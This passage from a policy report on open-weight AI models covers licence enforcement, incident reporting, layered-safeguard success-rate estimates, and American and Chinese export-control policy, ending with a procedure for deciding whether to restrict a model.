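Srikumar and colleagues explain why licences are hard to enforce. Usually only the rights owner or someone acting for them can enforce a licence, so a woman whose face appears in a fake nude cannot sue under it. The developer could sue, but it would have to find the violator and pay for a case that brings it little benefit. Terms can also be vague or contradictory, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights.

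Restrictive licences conflict with the open-source principle that anyone may use software for any purpose. Srikumar and colleagues warn that such licences may also drive users to models with fewer conditions, which could reduce investment in the safest ones. Hosts could make licences more useful by listing the ones whose terms are clear enough for moderators to apply. Developers would then have a reason to copy those terms, and uploaders would know what to expect.

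California's AI Transparency Act requires a large developer that licenses an image generator to make licensees keep the generator's ability to add disclosures. The developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that someone has removed that ability. Revocation may stop a business that wants to obey the law from using the generator, but the file on its computer will still work.

### Reporting incidents

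Someone who notices a dangerous fault needs to know where to report it. Srikumar and colleagues recommend that developers, hosts and builders all run secure reporting channels for outsiders, protect employees who speak up, and send anonymised cases to shared collections such as the AI Incident Database. One clinic may dismiss a strange answer as bad luck, but a shared record could show that twenty clinics using the same model have had the same problem.

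Reporting laws put most of the burden on developers, which suits closed models better. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Both companies can search their own logs for answers, but the developer of an open model may learn of an incident only from news reports. API providers and builders are more likely to see incidents first, so a reporting rule for open models should also require them to tell the developer.

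### Warning people who run old copies

Suppose a nurse finds that the clinic's assistant recommends an unsafe painkiller dose for children. A working system would handle the warning like this:

1. The clinic reports the answer to the developer, with the exact version of the model and details of its own fine-tuning.
2. The developer tries the same question on the original weights, to find out whether the fault came from its training or the clinic's.
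3. If the original is at fault, the developer publishes a numbered notice that lists the affected versions, and offers a corrected model or a filter rule.
4. The host puts the notice on the model's page and on the pages of models that people have made from it. If people had to sign in to download the model, the host can also write to them.
5. API providers tell their customers and switch them to the corrected version. Builders who run their own copy test the new version and install it.

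The warning is most likely to get lost at the fourth step. Adapters don't always say which model they started from, and many people download without an account. Programs that run models could check each file's hash against a public list of faulty versions when they load it, but this would miss the clinic's fine-tuned version. A fingerprint in the weights that survived fine-tuning could link that version to the original, although someone who wanted to hide the connection might be able to remove the fingerprint. A computer that never goes online would not receive the warning.

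A notice about weak refusals needs different handling from one about wrong doses, because it also tells abusers which old version to look for. Before publishing the notice, the developer should give hosts and API providers a few days to withdraw that version, so that abusers who read the notice have more trouble finding it.

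## Judging whether the layers are enough and when to limit access

Every safeguard misses some of the people who might misuse a model and fails to stop some of those it reaches. Together, several imperfect safeguards may stop most attempts to cause a particular harm or very few, depending on who is trying. A rough calculation shows how much the result varies and helps identify the layer most worth improving.

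### Multiplying the layers

The calculation covers one kind of attacker at a time. For each layer, c is the share of attempts that meet the layer, and e is the share of those attempts that it stops. The layer lets through 1 − c × e of all attempts. If the layers work independently, multiplying these figures gives the share of attempts that get past all of them:

success rate = (1 − c₁ × e₁) × (1 − c₂ × e₂) × …

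The numbers in these two cases are invented:

| Attacker | Layer | c | e | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user of a hosted image service | Host | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| | Application | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| | Distribution platform | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Skilled group running a model privately | Host | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| | Patched targets | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

For the casual user, about 11% of attempts succeed (0.55 × 0.52 × 0.37). The three layers together stop nearly nine in ten attempts, although none of them stops two thirds on its own. For the skilled group, 57% of attempts succeed (0.95 × 0.60). This group rarely deals with a host that checks anything, and almost all its failures happen because the target has already fixed the flaw.

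A stricter host would hardly help against the skilled group. Even if the host stopped every attempt it met, 54% of the group's attempts would still succeed. Doubling the effect of patching, from 0.4 to 0.8, would cut the success rate to 19%.

Results from audits and tests can replace some of the invented numbers. When AI Forensics examined popular image apps on Hugging Face, only 3% checked the finished picture. Using 0.03 instead of 0.8 for the application layer raises the casual user's calculated success rate from 11% to 20%. Coverage also depends on what the attacker knows, so c is close to zero for a buyer who knows which DNA suppliers don't screen orders.

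The result is the success rate for a single attempt. If attempts are independent, a casual user who makes ten has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing an account after a few blocked requests may therefore prevent more misuse than a slightly better filter. The calculation also counts every attempt that no layer stops as a success, although a beginner may still fail through lack of skill.

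An assessor can find the marginal risk by repeating the calculation for what the same attacker would do without the open model. Suppose the skilled group would otherwise use a closed model whose operator would stop half the attempts. With the same patched targets, 30% would succeed, so the open release adds 27 percentage points. It would add less if an older open model already served the group almost as well.

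### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the layers' miss rates assumes that each layer is as likely to stop an attempt that earlier layers missed as any other attempt, which is often too optimistic. If two filters each stop 80% of harmful requests, 4% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% do when both miss the same requests.

Content filters seem to share weaknesses. In the *PGuard* tests, none of the five other filters scored above 0.21 on exam-style biology questions, so running all five would probably catch little more than running one. Companies that install the same free filter share its blind spots, so a trick that works on one company's service will probably work on another's.

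When several layers might fail together, an assessor can get a pessimistic figure by counting only the strongest of them. For the casual user, counting only the distribution platform gives a success rate of 37%, and the true rate is probably between 11% and 37%. For the skilled group, the pessimistic figure is 60%, barely above the original 57%, because the group was already relying on the weakness of a single layer.

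Layers in different fields are less likely to share a weakness. Clever wording may get a request past a content filter, but it doesn't help get a DNA order past a supplier. A wealthy and skilled group might still get past both, which is a reason to calculate its success rate separately instead of averaging it with everyone else's.

### How much harm a success does

A success rate of 11% might be tolerable for spam but disastrous for a biological weapon. The expected harm in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the harm from each success.

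If people make 10,000 attempts to generate fake nudes and 11% succeed, the result is 1,100 images. If someone tries to start a pandemic once every ten years, the layers stop 99% of attempts, and each success kills a million people, the result is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. The pandemic attempts do this with a success rate of 1%, less than a tenth of the rate for fake nudes.

The average also doesn't show how the two harms are spread over time. Image cases occur steadily, so platforms can learn from them and improve their filters, which helps later victims but not the first ones. Pandemic attempts would cause no deaths in most decades, but a single attempt could kill a million people before anyone had learned anything from it.

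Small errors in the estimated success rate also matter more here. If the layers stopped 90% of the pandemic attempts instead of 99%, the average toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. There are too few attempts to tell those two rates apart from experience. For the gravest harms, an assessor should therefore judge whether the result is acceptable at the pessimistic end of the range.

### Monitoring before restricting

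When the layers are not enough, limiting access is the obvious safeguard to add, but it also has drawbacks. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the agency's 2024 report, compared restriction with two alternatives. The government could monitor open models and prepare to act, or it could accept openness and perhaps promote it with subsidies and purchasing rules.

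Restriction could make it harder for people to build weapons, but it could also slow outside research on safety and push investment and talent to more permissive countries. If other countries kept publishing capable models, the risk would remain whatever the United States did. Promoting openness would burden developers least but leave the government less able to understand new risks. NTIA preferred monitoring, which gives officials time to hire experts and lets them target specific dangers. It admitted that monitoring would need a lot of money, which agencies could waste by doing the work badly.

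Monitoring works much better for harms that appear gradually and leave evidence than for a sudden catastrophe. *Beyond the Binary* warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

Governments also have less time to react than they did in 2024. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, so the gap between closed and open models is roughly how much warning a government gets. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, but by mid-2026 the average gap was about four months. A government that moves as slowly as the White House did on DNA screening can't rely on monitoring first and restricting later unless it has already decided which findings will trigger which limits.

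### What each restriction can stop

| Restriction | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Misuse during the early stages | Everything after the weights are public |
| Vetted access | Use by people without an approved reason | Leaks by approved people |
| Capability threshold | Publication of models that fail a test | Abilities the test misses |
| Export control | Foreign access to chips, private weights or hosted models | Published weights and misuse at home |
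| Ban | Open listings and commercial use | Private copies |

One commenter quoted by NTIA wanted developers to stage their releases, withholding the weights until a long enough period of limited access had passed without substantial harm. This check is useful but partial, because during the early stages the developer can usually monitor requests and block accounts, and the model's refusals are still in place. A trial without substantial harm under those protections is weak evidence of what will happen once people can remove them, so the developer also needs to test the most dangerous modified copy it can make.

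For models above a safety threshold that still have clear scientific value, *Beyond the Binary* proposes vetted access. Approved researchers could download the weights under rules like those of UK Biobank, which shares medical data with trusted users. Others could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. A sandbox is safer because its users can't leak the weights. But it doesn't suit a security team that must keep stolen passwords on its own machines, as Hugging Face's staff had to after the July break-in.

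Under both arrangements, someone has to decide which models require them. A threshold based on training computation or model size is easy to check but may miss harmful models. The American definition of a "dual-use" model starts at 10 billion weights, and NTIA points out that people make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with much smaller models. A threshold based on dangerous abilities matches the harm better, but it depends on good tests and on developers using the same ones.

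*Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can withhold a model for safety reasons while another publishes a similar one with little testing. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. DeepSeek published an open model, R1, whose updated version scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous.

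Export controls limit what people may send or provide to foreigners. Another article from Just Security argues that applying them to open models would end open access by forcing developers to check each user's identity, and would do little about domestic misuse. It recommends deciding model by model.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) focuses on the enforcement of a ban and what it would mean for countries' control over their own technology. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes banning only models that fail a safety review and enforcing the ban through hosts and cloud companies.

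Such a ban can be added to the same calculation as another layer. If it covered 30% of the skilled group's attempts and stopped 80% of those, the group's success rate would fall from 57% to 43%. These numbers are also invented, and the real coverage would depend heavily on the model. A group that wants to run a model as large as GLM-5.3 may have to rent machines from a cloud company. Someone running an image generator on a gaming computer doesn't need a cloud company, and needs a host only for the first download.

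### How a rival release weakens a restriction

All these limits lose much of their effect when another developer publishes a comparable model. Suppose five companies could build one, and each has a 20% chance of publishing it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 67%. A rule that stops one of the five from publishing lowers this only to 59%, while a rule that stops four lowers it to 20%. A country with one or two of the leading developers can therefore gain little time by acting alone.

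A brief American restriction in June 2026 shows how quickly pressure to limit access builds. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own employees, access to two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was unprecedented for export controls to cover access to a model as well as the model itself.

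The government let some named partners use the models again, and lifted the order after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Lawfare noted that Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order.

GLM-5.2 was worse at building attacks than even the earlier Mythos Preview, so it could not fully replace Anthropic's models. An ordinary programmer who lost access to those models could switch to it fairly easily, but someone who wanted the strongest hacking abilities could not. A rival release can therefore make a restriction unpopular while the restriction still limits access to those abilities.

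### What a delay is worth

Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. They can still give defenders time, and the value of that time depends on how defenders use it.

For software flaws, a simple model gives a rough answer. Let defenders repair a share r of the remaining flaws each month. After m months, (1 − r)^m of the flaws are left. If attackers then get the model and exploit the remaining flaws at a steady rate, while repairs continue as before, the delay prevents this share of the total damage:

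share prevented = 1 − (1 − r)^m

With a delay of four months, defenders who repair 30% of the remaining flaws each month prevent about 76% of the damage, while those who repair 3% a month prevent about 11%. These repair rates are invented, but the results of Project Glasswing suggest that a browser maker and a small volunteer project could easily differ that much.

This analysis leaves out several important factors. Programmers keep adding new flaws, and attackers may get a similar AI model early through a leak. Restriction can also slow repairs by keeping the AI model from defenders outside the programme, who still face attackers with older tools in the meantime. Honest users who don't work in security also lose access to the AI model for four months.

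A delay has different effects on other harms. If a better image generator comes out four months late and nobody uses the time to improve detection or removal, some people escape harm during those months, but the abuse then continues as it would have. If a defence against a new virus takes three years to prepare, four months is a ninth of the time needed, so the delay is useful mainly when that work is already well under way.

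### American policy

The United States had not generally restricted the publication of weights by late 2026. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. The government abandoned it that May, two days before it was due to take effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concluded in August that the US government had no legal tool for controlling weights.

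That may go slightly too far. The order to Anthropic suggests that the Commerce Department could try a similar order against an American company about to publish a dangerous model. But Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the use of these powers on AI as unsettled. Officials could not use such an order to recall weights that were already public, and they would struggle to apply it to a Chinese company uploading its own model.

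Constitutional objections are another obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The first protections could be the firm deadlines and court review that the encryption rules in Bernstein's case lacked.

In August the administration introduced a voluntary safety review for new frontier models but reportedly exempted American open models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The White House did not plan to publish how the review worked. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can undo an open release. Even without the exemption, though, the review could have prevented an open release only if the company agreed to wait.

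Chinese models drew tougher proposals. In July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that the government would put some Chinese developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. By 15 October it had not done so over the alleged distillation of American models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, described a mixture of measures instead: bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. Less than a week later, China's commerce ministry said it opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, as Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported. In November the disclosure rule for American users of Chinese models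 was still a proposal.

Sanctions would not remove copies that people have already downloaded, but they might affect later releases. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Chinese companies as giving model weights away and selling the services around them. If sanctions cut off much of that income, the companies would have less reason to publish the next model. They might instead keep publishing and look for customers elsewhere.

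Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right choke points. Computing power is the most plausible one, because a company needs many advanced chips to train a leading model. On 15 November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau released a rule to stop customers from getting round the chip controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres (BIS, 2026). The rule could slow the next Chinese model or make it more expensive, but it has no effect on a small model that someone already has at home.

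Even this choke point is weakening. Z.ai trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, entirely on Huawei chips, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also points to gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market in chips. It concludes that people will get round any single point of control, and suggests combining limits on training computation with limits on access to running models. Restrictions therefore need several layers, just as safeguards do.

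### Chinese policy

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, so a limit in China could do more than an American one to slow their spread. Cheung and Wang report growing support there for tiered rules. In May, at a roundtable held by the country's Supreme People's Court, the law scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose models would file information with a regulator and publish freely.
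- Developers of frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers of models that bear on national security would generally not publish them, or would do so only within a strictly controlled group.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid publication of any model whose weights could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the criterion about computer flaws would rule out GLM-5.3 and probably most good coding models. A workable rule would need a threshold for how much a model must add to what people can already do.

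Scholars had only proposed these measures, but by early July the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by Cheung and Wang. The government also has reasons to keep models open. Developers abroad help improve them, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them, and banks and the military can run them without depending on a foreign supplier. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the models changed little for China's own security, because few people had the computers to run the largest ones at a threatening scale.

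In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control, but he is sure it could stop Chinese companies from publishing their models if it wanted to. He suggests that officials may be content to wait because American models are ahead, so any new danger will probably appear in those models first and leave time to block Chinese releases. Waiting makes sense only if the danger becomes apparent in the American models and American companies tell others about it. Webster also notes that Beijing could respond to a biological threat by requiring safer training data instead of forbidding open release.

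On 16 October two ministries took the more formal step of releasing a draft revision of China's list of controlled technologies. It would forbid the export of 14 more technologies and restrict another 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, counted 23 AI technologies on the list, from advanced large models to agents. Despite that headline, the controls were not yet in force, and China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described them as proposed on 2 November. If officials treated posting weights on a foreign site as an export, the final list could end some open releases.

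Companies may also close models for business reasons. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 private, then resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8 while asking other companies running the model for a share of their revenue. How long a restriction elsewhere will last depends partly on such commercial decisions, as well as on government policy.

### A procedure for combining layers and limits

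A developer or regulator deciding about a particular model could proceed as follows:

1. Name the harm, the kinds of attacker and the steps each would take. Estimate how often each kind would succeed without the open model.
2. Test the most dangerous modified version of the model, and compare it with the open models people already have. If it adds almost nothing, restricting it alone will achieve almost nothing. The safeguards against the existing models may still need work.
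3. Calculate the success rate for each kind of attacker, once with independent layers and once with related layers failing together. Use measured values of c and e where they exist, and a range where they don't.
4. Multiply by the number of attempts and the harm from each success, subtract the harm that would happen anyway, and set the result beside what honest users and defenders would gain from release. For a harm that nobody could reverse, judge by the pessimistic figure.
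5. If the added harm is acceptable, publish with the layers in place. Decide in advance what evidence would change that judgement, who will collect it and what they will do, since recalling the weights will not be possible.
6. If it is not acceptable, find the layer where improvement would prevent the most harm. When defenders can strengthen that layer within months, stage the release and give them early access, including small organisations and volunteers who maintain widely used software.
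7. When no layer can be made good enough in time and a success could be catastrophic, keep the weights private. Offer researchers a sandbox and defenders a monitored service. Consider removing the dangerous knowledge and training a version that can be published.
8. Estimate how long the limit will last before someone else publishes an equivalent. If other developers are close, seek an agreement that covers them, and spend first on the defences that will still work when it fails.
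9. Set a date for review, and publish the conditions for lifting the limit. If defenders have not used the time, find out whether they lacked money, staff or access before extending it.

Steps 3 and 4 will often produce a wide range instead of a single answer. When one end of the range supports publication and the other doesn't, a short staged release is usually better, because the developer can still publish later. The delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the extra weeks to measure the layer that caused the uncertainty.
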